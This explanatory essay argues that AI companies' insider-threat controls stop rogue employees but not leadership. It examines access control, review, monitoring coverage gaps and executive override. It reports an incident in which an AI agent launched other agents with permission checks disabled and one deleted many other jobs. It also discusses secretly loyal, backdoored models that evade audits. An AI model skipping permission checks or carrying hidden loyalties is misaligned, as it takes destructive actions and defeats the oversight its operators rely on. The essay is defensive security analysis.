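# Why insider-threat controls against rogue employees fail against company leadership

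## How AI companies guard against a rogue employee

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access uses it to harm the organisation or others. The *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, a standard reference from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, includes anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's assets and could use it, maliciously or unintentionally, in a way that hurts the organisation. This definition covers an engineer who sells a trade secret and one who leaves an unlocked laptop on a train. Because it doesn't depend on rank, it also covers a chief executive.

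Most insider-threat programmes are designed with ordinary employees in mind. Companies that develop advanced AI models use them to stop staff from stealing a model, tampering with it or using it for private purposes. The company's leadership decides how strict the programme is and whom it exempts. Leadership here means the chief executive and the few other executives who can set security policy, grant exceptions or dismiss the people who run the controls. Controls that stop an engineer may therefore fail to stop leadership. This weakness comes from the company's structure and exists even if no leader means harm.

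### What the companies are protecting

The most valuable asset is a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computers to run them can use the model without its maker's filters and monitoring. A person who can alter the training data or training code can change how future models behave, and in the worst case could build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one actor's interests. System prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's text, are easier to change than training data or code, and editing one sentence can alter a product for everyone who uses it.

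AI companies also hold versions of their models that the public never sees, including helpful-only models, which lack the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers need these or similar models for testing, because they can't measure whether a model could carry out a dangerous task if it refuses to try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's own work, has a separate entry for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 "with reduced refusals". According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a statement from the end of August, some early-access partners and outside testers of hacking ability use models whose cyber safeguards the company has reduced.

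An employee with access to a company's computing clusters can run many copies of a model at once, for any purpose. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, usually begins before the public can use the model and sometimes never leads to a release. In February Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as widely deployed within the company for research, model training and security, both with and without human operators. By the summer the company also had a model called Model 2 that it did not plan to release, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model available outside the company. At least for a time, only insiders and people who break in can misuse such a model.

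### Access, monitoring and review

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of seventeen security controls that it planned for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. ASL-3 is a tier of protections in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required these protections for models that crossed certain capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) calls the list non-binding and says that many of the measures were already in place. Several of the controls, such as software patching and the vetting of hardware suppliers, mainly concern outside attackers. The controls that concern employees fall into three groups.

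**Access control** determines who can reach what. Its basic principle is least privilege, which means each person gets only the permissions their job requires. Anthropic's plan called for several clearance levels, permissions set by role, and compartments that limit how far one compromised account can reach. It also called for research tools that let people work without direct access to the weights.

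Two further rules cover people who need sensitive access. Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. For example, an engineer may write a change to a training system, but only someone else can put it into use. In its catalogue of security controls, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies this rule to security staff too, advising that those who administer access should not also administer the audit function. Multi-party authorisation, a narrower rule, requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action.

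Suppose an engineer at a company with Anthropic's planned controls has to work on the model weights to fix a fault. The engineer has no standing permission, so they file a request with a written justification and confirm it with a physical security key. Another employee approves or declines it. If the request is approved, the system grants temporary access with the fewest permissions the job requires; otherwise, the engineer gets no access. Someone in security or engineering management makes most of these decisions much earlier, by defining what each role may do, and the approver decides only what those rules leave open. The security team may also follow up on a strange request, usually by suspending the account while they ask questions.

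**Monitoring** is based on the assumption that some people will misuse access they legitimately hold. It relies on logs of who signed in, which files they opened and what left the network. Anthropic planned to gather its main security logs in one place, run automated detection across them and also monitor access to the model weights manually. It also planned to physically sweep for hidden listening devices and to set up decoys, including fake model weights. No employee has a good reason to open a decoy, so anyone who does is immediately suspicious.

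An analyst first reviews the alert and decides whether it is a false alarm. If it isn't, the analyst opens a case and passes it up to security managers, human resources and lawyers. They can cut off the employee's access, interview or dismiss the employee, or call the police. Monitoring can stop a rogue employee only if someone reads the alert and has the authority to act on it.

In **review**, a second person checks a proposed change to code, infrastructure or a model's configuration before it takes effect. Anthropic's list required code review for all production code and security-team review for infrastructure changes. A change does not go in without the reviewer's approval. Most rejected changes are mistakes, so the engineer usually just rewrites them. A change that looks like a deliberate back door becomes a security case and is handled in the same way as an alert. Software now does part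 of the reviewing. Anthropic's August statement mentions automated review of infrastructure code before it merges, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from the company's account that humans no longer do most of its internal code review.

Each family of controls covers for weaknesses in the others. An engineer trying to copy the weights might talk a colleague into approving access, but the download would still show up in the logs. Disabling the logs would take a code change, which a reviewer would see. The controls work because the engineer has no power over the approver, the analyst or the reviewer, and cannot fire them, set their pay or tell them to drop the matter.

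### How far the controls fall short against staff

Anthropic has published a good deal about the considerable limits of its own controls. On 14 May 2025 it made what it described as a minor revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy, amending a footnote so that the ASL-3 Security Standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group.

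The amendment left every control in place, but the company no longer committed to the standard holding against a skilled employee acting alone, without a foreign government's involvement. The number of people this covers depends on whom Anthropic counts as skilled, but those who work closest to the weights of a leading model tend to be expert engineers. The exclusion still applied in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, lists the ten weight-security controls the company described at that time, including two-party approval for access to the weights, caps on outbound data and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. It also stated that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the bar of stopping sophisticated insiders and the most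 capable state attackers.

Monitoring has gaps of a more mundane kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has an appendix on how the company watches the use of its models by its own staff. Two AI monitors read samples of that traffic after the fact. Coverage depends heavily on the route by which the traffic arrives, and in particular on whether it comes through one of the common agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task by itself. The passages that thezvi quotes and the summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* give these rates:

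| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful tool use in common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
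| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Even the controls in the upper rows of the table apply only to "most internal users." A second stage of the monitoring filters out false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 agent transcripts a week. According to thezvi, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine hits. Anthropic conceded that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring and withheld the details from the public version.

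The monitors look for misbehaviour by AI agents, so they are an imperfect guide to how well the company watches people. But an employee who wanted to misuse a model would probably use agents to do it, and the record of what the agents did would then be the main evidence. Anthropic aims to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by both human and AI insiders. It calls this goal "eyes on everything" and had not yet reached it in August.

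In one incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent launched more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The incident was discovered only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Nobody has suggested that the employee meant any harm, but someone who did, and who avoided breaking anything, might have left no trace.

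A second failure lasted far longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate Claude's answers, because that traffic was flagged as internal use. The gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the same flag also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no concerning misuse. Also in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of the breach.

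Some of these gaps have since narrowed. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents and cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It acknowledged that its earlier work had missed evaluations, where it had mostly only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

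Outsiders have examined the monitoring only in part. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking it and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. In October METR also published a review of the section of the August report to which the monitoring appendix belongs. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They therefore assessed the company's description of its systems without inspecting the systems themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but redacted nothing.

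The US Department of Justice describes a recent case of an alleged rogue employee at OpenAI in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI personnel found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that it had been there for about two days. Security cameras had recorded an engineer, employed at OpenAI since July 2025, near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to enter it. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and dismissed him, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. The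 charge is an allegation, and his lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

If the allegations are true, the controls worked only in part. The engineer got into a room that was closed to him. He also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look up internal documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the company told the outlet that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly restricted repositories, and that its main repository does not hold the model weights. Once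 somebody found the recorder, however, the response was quick. The company had camera footage and the power to dismiss the engineer, and it had a strong reason to call the FBI because he was allegedly spying on its own executives.

### From the employee to the executive

All of this machinery points downwards. At each stage somebody with authority over the employee, or at least independent of the employee, makes the decision. Follow the chain of authority up and it ends with leadership. Anthropic's list of controls includes an Executive Risk Council, "sponsored by executive leadership", to oversee the security programmes. The argument that insider-threat controls fail against leadership rests on three claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

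1. Leadership configures the controls. It sets the policy, the budget and the exemptions, and it appoints the people in charge.
2. Leadership can override the controls. Where a rule applies to everyone on paper, an executive can still lean on the approver, the analyst or the reviewer, or replace them.
3. Nothing else then restrains leadership. Once the internal controls have given way, no one inside or outside the company is able to stop the act or punish it.

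Leadership's power to configure security controls is the easiest of its powers to document. Anthropic rewrote the scope of its security standard in 2025, and in 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. AsiaOne reported that a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August. According to the report, employees had raised concerns with top leaders and the board for years, and some had concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. The reassignments strengthened security, but leaders could use the same authority to weaken it.

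Some controls may be harder for leadership to override than others, depending on how they work. If a chief executive can configure and override all of them, they cannot be relied on to restrain that person, but other checks might still do so. The directors might be able to dismiss the chief executive, an auditor or a government agency might find out, and employees might report an order or refuse to carry it out. Whether any of these checks would be effective may differ from one company to the next.

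## How executive authority gets past each control

An engineer who wants the model weights has to file a request and wait for a decision, but a chief executive can change who may ask, who decides and what happens after a refusal. Chief executives can do this because they set the policy, grant exceptions, order actions directly, hire and dismiss the people who run the controls, and decide who sees logs and findings. Each of these five powers weakens a different part of the control system.

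### Five powers and the controls they defeat

Leadership can get past access control by **setting the policy**. An access system checks each request against rules about who may do what, and leadership writes or approves those rules. If a new policy gives some role direct access to the weights, the software grants it, the log records an ordinary event and the detection tools raise no alarm, because nothing has violated the policy. Definitions of a secure model have the same problem. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, preserving a model's integrity means that no actor can make "unauthorized or secret edits" to its weights, training data or training infrastructure. An edit that leadership approves counts as authorised, so only the ban on secret edits would still constrain a chief executive. This matters because *AIs with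 Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, names "an executive at an AI company" among those a secretly loyal model might serve.

Leaders can also reject a rule that their security staff want. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), which draws lessons for nuclear operators from failures in many fields, describes the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In 1984, after her government's crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. Two of the guards killed her that October. Her objection to sorting guards by religion was serious, and she may have been right to make it, but the people responsible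 for her safety could only advise her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security professionals "solely for personal or political reasons", but this leaves leaders to judge their own reasons.

**Granting exceptions** lets leaders bypass rules that still apply to everyone else. A company may require two people to approve any access to the weights and then exempt a small group "for speed". This attracts less attention than a change of policy, because nobody else's work changes. If the exemption extends to logging, a later investigator will have very little evidence. The motive can be simple impatience. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Management Override*, a guidance page for public bodies, describes some people who bypass controls as having "too many important things to do" to comply with them. The head of an organisation can also act as if exempt. Bunn and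 Sagan cite John Deutch, who as director of the CIA handled highly sensitive classified information on an insecure computer with an internet connection, as an insider who plausibly meant no harm.

**Ordering an action directly** gets past separation of duties and review. A chief executive who lacks permission to change the training code can tell an engineer who has it to make the change. The engineer files a request from the right role and truthfully says that the chief executive asked for it. The approver then has to decide whether to block the head of the company. Managers far below the chief executive often give orders of this kind too. Bunn and Sagan write that managers are often tempted to have employees bend security rules to raise productivity, meet a deadline or avoid inconvenience. At some nuclear sites, guards patrolled with unloaded guns, apparently because shift managers wanted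 to prevent accidental shots.

**Leadership can hire and dismiss the people who run the controls**, which weakens every control that relies on human judgement. The approver, the analyst and the reviewer are independent of the engineer but not of leadership, which sets their pay and budget, promotes them and decides whom they report to. Leadership may never need to fire anyone, since suddenly reassigning one person who refused a request will discourage the rest of the team from refusing. Separation of duties also loses most of its value if the same executive can replace the people in both roles.

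An executive can defeat monitoring by **deciding who sees logs and findings**. Everyone who handles an analyst's case ultimately works for the chief executive. An executive can stop a case without deleting any records by restricting the file to a few people, handing the investigation to a loyal deputy or closing it for lack of evidence. Access to findings can also warn people that they are under investigation. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's internal database for his own name to check whether anyone was investigating him. An executive who gets regular security briefings might learn as much without searching.

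Managers can corrupt the tests of a control as well as its results. At the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which stores weapons-grade uranium, the contractor Wackenhut supplied the guards and took part in mock attacks that tested their response. In January 2004, the US Department of Energy's inspector general found that Wackenhut's management had been telling guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings would be attacked and by how many people. Until 2003, the guard force received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for these exercises. The scores were therefore an unreliable measure of the site's security.

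### Legitimate authority and override

All five powers have proper uses. If a security team discovers an intruder copying model weights, and the second person who must approve shutting down the cluster is on a plane, somebody must be able to waive the second approval. Leaders also need to be able to change policies that are outdated or mistaken.

A widely used internal control framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, distinguishes between improper and proper departures from a control by management. Management override, a term that auditing standards also use, means overruling policies or procedures "for illegitimate purposes", either for personal gain or to make the organisation's performance or compliance look better. Management intervention means departing from a control for a legitimate purpose, which is sometimes necessary because no process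 can anticipate every condition. Managers generally intervene openly, under a policy or with disclosure to the appropriate staff, but they usually leave overrides undocumented and intend to cover them up.

Proper and improper orders differ in purpose, which a reviewer can't observe. An improper order may use the same words as a proper one and come from the same person with the same urgency. If, for illustration, 999 of every 1,000 unusual orders from a chief executive are proper, a reviewer who refuses them all will block 999 proper orders to stop one improper one. Most reviewers will learn to comply, as most companies would want them to, and a dishonest executive can exploit that habit.

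COSO's definition of override is also too narrow for an AI company because it depends on a motive such as personal gain or better-looking figures. An executive may skip a safety test out of an honest belief that a rival is about to do something worse, and the control still fails. It makes more sense to judge an exception by features that other people can check. A legitimate exception is recorded, expires, and is promptly disclosed to someone the executive doesn't control. That last condition is stricter than COSO's disclosure to "appropriate personnel", since telling one's own subordinates brings very little scrutiny. Disclosure gives others a chance to object while the damage is still small, though it won't make a bad policy good. In an emergency it can wait until the next morning, so the requirement needn't slow anyone down.

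### Two reviewers with the same boss

An example with invented numbers shows how much deference weakens controls. Two reviewers check sensitive requests, and each independently refuses an improper one 90% of the time. A rogue employee therefore gets past both 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. A monitor then catches 80% of the improper requests that both reviewers approve, so the employee succeeds in 0.2% of attempts.

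If an executive gives the order, there is a 50% chance that both reviewers treat it as authorised and approve it. Otherwise, they judge it like any other request, and it passes 1% of the time. The order therefore gets past the reviewers in 50% + (50% × 1%) = 50.5% of cases. The table shows how added safeguards affect both kinds of request.

| Safeguards | Rogue employee succeeds | Executive's order succeeds |
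|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 1% | 50.5% |
| Three reviewers under the same boss | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Two reviewers and one outside the chain of command | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| Two reviewers and a monitor that leadership can't influence | 0.2% | 10.1% |
| Two reviewers and a monitor that leadership can switch off | 0.2% | 50.5% |

Adding a third reviewer under the same boss cuts a rogue employee's success rate to a tenth but barely lowers an executive's, because an order that looks authorised to the first two reviewers will look authorised to the third. A reviewer outside the chain of command, who still refuses 90% of the time whoever is asking, cuts the executive's success rate to a tenth too. Both kinds of reviewer work equally well against the rogue employee, so a company that tests its controls only against employees would never notice the difference.

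The two reviewers have the same boss, who can cause both of their checks to fail. Engineers call this common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". In machines, the shared cause may be vibration, heat or bad maintenance. According to *Common cause failures*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, it undoes the benefit of redundancy by creating a single point of failure. For example, two backup pumps in the same basement give little protection from a flood.

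The arithmetic can be put in general form. Let *c* be the chance that the reviewers all treat the order as authorised, *p* the chance that a single reviewer lets an improper request through on its merits, and *n* the number of reviewers. The order then passes with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *pⁿ*

Adding reviewers shrinks *pⁿ* towards zero but doesn't change *c*, so the executive's chance of success never falls below *c*. Only a reviewer whose judgement doesn't depend on the executive can lower that chance further.

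Multi-party authorisation also failed in this way in 2004, when thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, and both men helped them. The rule depended on one manager resisting if the other gave in, but the gang had put the same pressure on both.

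Extra checkers may make things worse. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could backfire. He gave three reasons: common-mode error (another name for common-cause failure); social shirking, where each person relies on the others to do the work; and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer. In the example, if adding a third reviewer led all three to shirk a little, so that each refused only 75% of the time, a rogue employee would get through 1.6% of the time, more often than with two careful reviewers.

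Sagan's argument has limits. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of his three hypotheses. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's hypotheses show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Likewise, a third reviewer is worth having if employees are the main worry.

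The least certain number in the example is the 50%. Specialists in human error have estimated similar quantities for decades, with shaky results. THERP, a method from 1983 that the nuclear industry still uses, gives a formula for how one person's failure raises the chance that the next will fail too. If *k* is the second person's ordinary failure rate and *a* is the degree of dependence, the second person fails after the first with probability *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*. The method has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, and "high" sets *a* at 50%. According to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), these values never had a documented technical basis. Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from the errors of student operators on a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for the eight pairs of actions they list ranged from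 about 20% to 100%, and each rested on only one or two cases in which both actions failed.

THERP also describes a milder problem than an executive's order. With *k* at 10% and high dependence, the first reviewer still fails only 10% of the time, and the second fails in 55% of those cases, so an improper request gets past both 5.5% of the time. The figure in the example is about nine times as high because the executive's order acts on both reviewers at once.

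Reviewers at a real AI company may be much braver or more timid than the example assumes. If the chance of reviewers deferring together were 10%, the executive's order would pass 10.9% of the time. At 1%, it would pass about 2% of the time, twice the rogue employee's rate. The size of the gap depends on the company's culture, but some gap remains as long as rank influences reviewers at all.

### Collusion between supervisor and agent

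Unlike the honest reviewers in the example, real ones may have their own reasons to overlook wrongdoing, and economists have a standard model of how that happens. Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, published in 1986, describes a hierarchy with three tiers. An agent at the bottom does the work and chooses how much effort to put in. A supervisor in the middle learns something about that effort and reports to a principal at the top, who can't observe it directly. In Tirole's main example, the agent makes pieces, some of them faulty. The supervisor tests a sample and reports the number of faults, while the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived.

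If the principal can see all payments between the supervisor and the agent, the principal can easily solve the problem by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, whatever the supervisor reports. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the principal can safely tie the agent's pay to the number of faults.

Secret payments ruin this arrangement. Suppose a bad report would cost the agent $40. If the agent trades a favour that costs $20 and is worth $20 to the supervisor for a clean report, both are better off. Tying the supervisor's pay to the report doesn't help in this example, because the two can choose whichever report earns them the most in total and split the gain. The principal would then do better not to hire a supervisor. Supervision keeps some of its value if the principal can observe another sign of quality.

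People who collude usually reward each other secretly with favours rather than money. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a quiet shop floor, and a defence contractor may later hire the official who dealt with it. Such bargains have no legal force, so they depend on long relationships in which each side can return favours or retaliate. Tirole therefore suggested that organisations move supervisors around, bring in auditors and consultants who won't stay long, and replace personal discretion with impersonal rules. He doubted that any of this was foolproof, since even special police units that monitor other police leave open the question of who will monitor them.

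The model of principal, supervisor and agent fits a security analyst who covers for a friend in engineering. Leadership is the principal in that case, and the model's diagnosis and remedies both apply. The model doesn't fit leadership's own misconduct in the same way, because in it the supervisor and agent deceive the principal. To cover that misconduct, the roles have to be reassigned so that the board or the public is the principal, the chief executive is the agent, and the head of security is the supervisor who is supposed to report on the chief executive.

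In this version the supervisor is in a weaker position than in Tirole's model. A worker has to reward the foreman secretly, but a chief executive can openly reward the head of security with a salary and a promotion, or threaten dismissal. Tirole notes in passing that a superior can use the power to fire as blackmail. He also allows for collusion at the top of a hierarchy against the people at the bottom, as in a conscript army, where the officers deal with one another for far longer than with any conscript. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended the model to bargains made before the act, in which the agent compensates the supervisor for not monitoring at all. Exempting an executive from logging has much the same effect, and nobody has to falsify a report afterwards.

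Two of Tirole's remedies, rotation and impersonal rules, are much weaker against a chief executive who can decide who rotates and rewrite the rules. His third, an independent auditor, works better if someone other than the chief executive hires the auditor. Tirole also assumes that people collude knowingly. A reviewer who sincerely believes an order is authorised isn't colluding, so measures against collusion won't stop the reviewer from approving it.

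### Accomplices and records

A good objection is that a chief executive probably can't retrain a model or move its weights alone. Other people have to write the code, run the cluster and keep quiet about it, and any of them could refuse, resign or talk. The work also leaves traces in logs, messages and computing bills. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to stay in power. There is also some evidence that insiders find it hard to recruit help. In one database of insider crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies of several insiders made up only about 10% of cases. But Bunn and Sagan conclude from this figure that conspiracies happen routinely and that security systems should be ready for them. The database also includes only crimes that were discovered.

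Leadership does need help, but help may be easier to find than the objection implies. A request has to satisfy every reviewer, whereas an executive needs only one person willing to carry out an order. If each engineer would independently refuse 90% of the time, an executive who can ask ten of them in turn has about a 65% chance of finding one who agrees.

However, each engineer who refuses is a witness who could report the request. If nine engineers have refused and each has a 10% chance of reporting it to someone beyond the executive's reach, the chance that at least one does is about 61%. This is the strongest part of the objection, but it holds only if such a person exists and the engineers know how to reach them. If they can report only to the company's own security department, the report goes back up to the executive.

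Many people who help a rogue executive won't know they are doing anything wrong. AI companies keep helpful-only models for safety testing, so an engineer who is told to give someone access to one has little reason to be suspicious. An executive can also discourage questions by calling a project confidential, which is usually true in a company full of trade secrets. Even people who know about the wrongdoing may say nothing if they benefit from it. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, guards had advance notice of mock attacks, and the cheating went on for many years before the inspector general exposed it.

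Records can be harder to dismiss than witnesses, and an executive who expects an investigation has reason to hesitate. But leadership may have decided what the company logs, how long it keeps the logs and who reads them. After jobs on its cluster were accidentally deleted, Anthropic had no log showing what the agent involved had meant to do. Even a complete record of who approved a training run doesn't show what the run did to the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says researchers can already give openly available models secret loyalties that black-box auditing, which tests a model only through its inputs and outputs, fails to detect.

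The strength of the objection therefore depends on the act. A long, plainly illegal project that needs dozens of experts would be hard to keep secret, even for a chief executive. A single instruction that takes an afternoon to carry out and resembles ordinary work would be much easier to hide, and gaining access to a powerful model may require only that. The objection also applies only if the work needs human staff, which may become less true as AI systems take over more of it.

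### What a check on leadership needs

The reviewer outside the chain of command cut the executive's success rate from 50.5% to 5.05%. Removing that reviewer's advantages one at a time shows what a check on leadership requires.

**Information.** If the executive can send the request by another route, the outside reviewer never sees it and the success rate goes back to 50.5%. The same happens if the reviewer receives a summary that leaves out the important part. Reviewers have to learn what happened through a channel that leadership can't close or edit.

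**Independence.** If the executive can dismiss the outside reviewer or set their bonus, all three reviewers answer to the same boss, and the rate is 50.05%. A separate reporting line isn't enough if leadership still controls the reviewer's budget or reappointment.

A check must have the power to stop the act or punish it. If the reviewer sees the request and objects but the order goes ahead anyway, the rate is again 50.5%. Stopping the act matters most where the harm is hard to undo, as when someone copies the weights to a place the company doesn't control. Punishment deters only leaders who expect to be caught and to face someone with authority over them.

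To stop an improper order, a check has to learn of it, withstand pressure and have the authority to intervene. Strength in one of these can't make up for weakness in another. If each holds half of the time, independently of the others, the check stops one improper order in eight. No single person or body needs to have all three. An employee may have the information and the board may have the power to dismiss the chief executive, but the information then has to reach the board without passing through leadership.

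## What corporate fraud shows about management override

Accountants have studied management override for longer than any other profession. A cashier can steal from the till, but overstating a whole company's profits requires changing its books, and senior managers have authority over the people who keep them. Auditors therefore have to look for override in every audit. Regulators, courts and investigators have also documented in detail cases that nobody caught in time.

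### The tests auditors must run

Firms that audit US public companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, auditors assume that managers can alter accounting records themselves or direct employees to do it, even where the controls appear to be working. Because override takes unpredictable forms, auditors must use three prescribed procedures to test for it, however honest they believe the managers to be.

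Auditors first examine journal entries, the records that move an amount from one account to another. Software generates most of them from sales, wages and purchases, but accountants enter some by hand, often while closing the books at the end of a quarter. A manual entry can turn a loss into a profit without money changing hands. Auditors must find out who can make such entries and who approves them, ask the accounting staff about unusual activity, pick entries from the general ledger (the company's master record) and check the evidence behind them. Signs of a suspicious entry include a round number, a rarely used account, a person who doesn't normally make entries, and a posting after the period closed with little or no explanation. Auditors must test some entries even if the controls over them seem effective.

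Auditors also compare the previous year's estimates with what actually happened. Suppose a company expects its customers to leave $10 million of bills unpaid, and the real figure is $16 million. The next year it expects $12 million and loses $18 million. Either mistake could be honest, but both made profits look higher, so the auditor has to consider whether managers are biasing the estimates on purpose.

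Finally, auditors ask what any large, unusual transaction was for. They have reason to worry if the deal is needlessly complex, if the other party couldn't pay without the company's help, or if managers care more about how to record it in the accounts than about its business purpose.

Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 240, whose compulsory tests cover the same areas. The IAASB, the international board that sets these standards, published the latest version, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, in 2025. It applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies that report by calendar year it will first apply to their 2027 accounts. The IAASB (2025) said the revision would sharpen the assessment of fraud risk, add a section on responding to suspected fraud and make the auditor's report clearer. Override was already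 a "significant risk" in every audit under the old version. According to a comparison by the website Ciferi, the new version makes explicit that auditors assess this risk for the financial statements as a whole.

These tests can miss fraud even when auditors do them carefully. An audit gives reasonable assurance rather than certainty. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and aren't expected to be experts at it, and several people who tell the same false story can mislead them. Some auditors also do the tests badly. *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025), a summary of PCAOB staff guidance by the law firm King & Spalding, lists two common deficiencies among others. Some auditors never checked that they had a complete set of entries, and some tested none of the entries that met their own criteria for fraud. If auditors don't check for completeness, an executive could keep a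 fraudulent entry off their list instead of disguising it.

*AS 2401* directs auditors who find fraud by senior management to bypass the chief executive and report it to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

### How often the top is involved

COSO, whose framework defines management override, commissioned *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study of accounting fraud at US public companies. The study used 1,759 enforcement releases, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued from 1998 to 2007, to identify 347 companies accused of fraud. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of cases, the chief financial officer in 65%, and at least one of the two in 89%, which means it named both in about 48%. In those cases, the company could not have relied on its chief financial officer to restrain its chief executive. The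 median fraud lasted two years and involved about $12 million.

The 89% figure applies only to accounting frauds, which tend to involve the people responsible for the accounts. It doesn't measure how much of all corporate wrongdoing starts at the top. The SEC named people for "some level of involvement", and most of the accused neither admitted nor denied guilt. Beasley and colleagues warn that the SEC has limited resources and may concentrate on cases it expects to win.

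Almost all of the companies had received a clean audit opinion on their last set of false accounts. This is weak evidence against the audit tests, because most of these frauds came before the tests existed. The US accounting profession made the tests compulsory in a standard issued in October 2002, and only 61 of the 347 companies published false accounts for periods after that year. The sample also leaves out the tests' successes, since a false entry that an auditor corrects before publication doesn't usually become an SEC case.

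*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers a wider range of fraud, from padded expenses to bribery. It uses 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories. Investigators each described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Position of the perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
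|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

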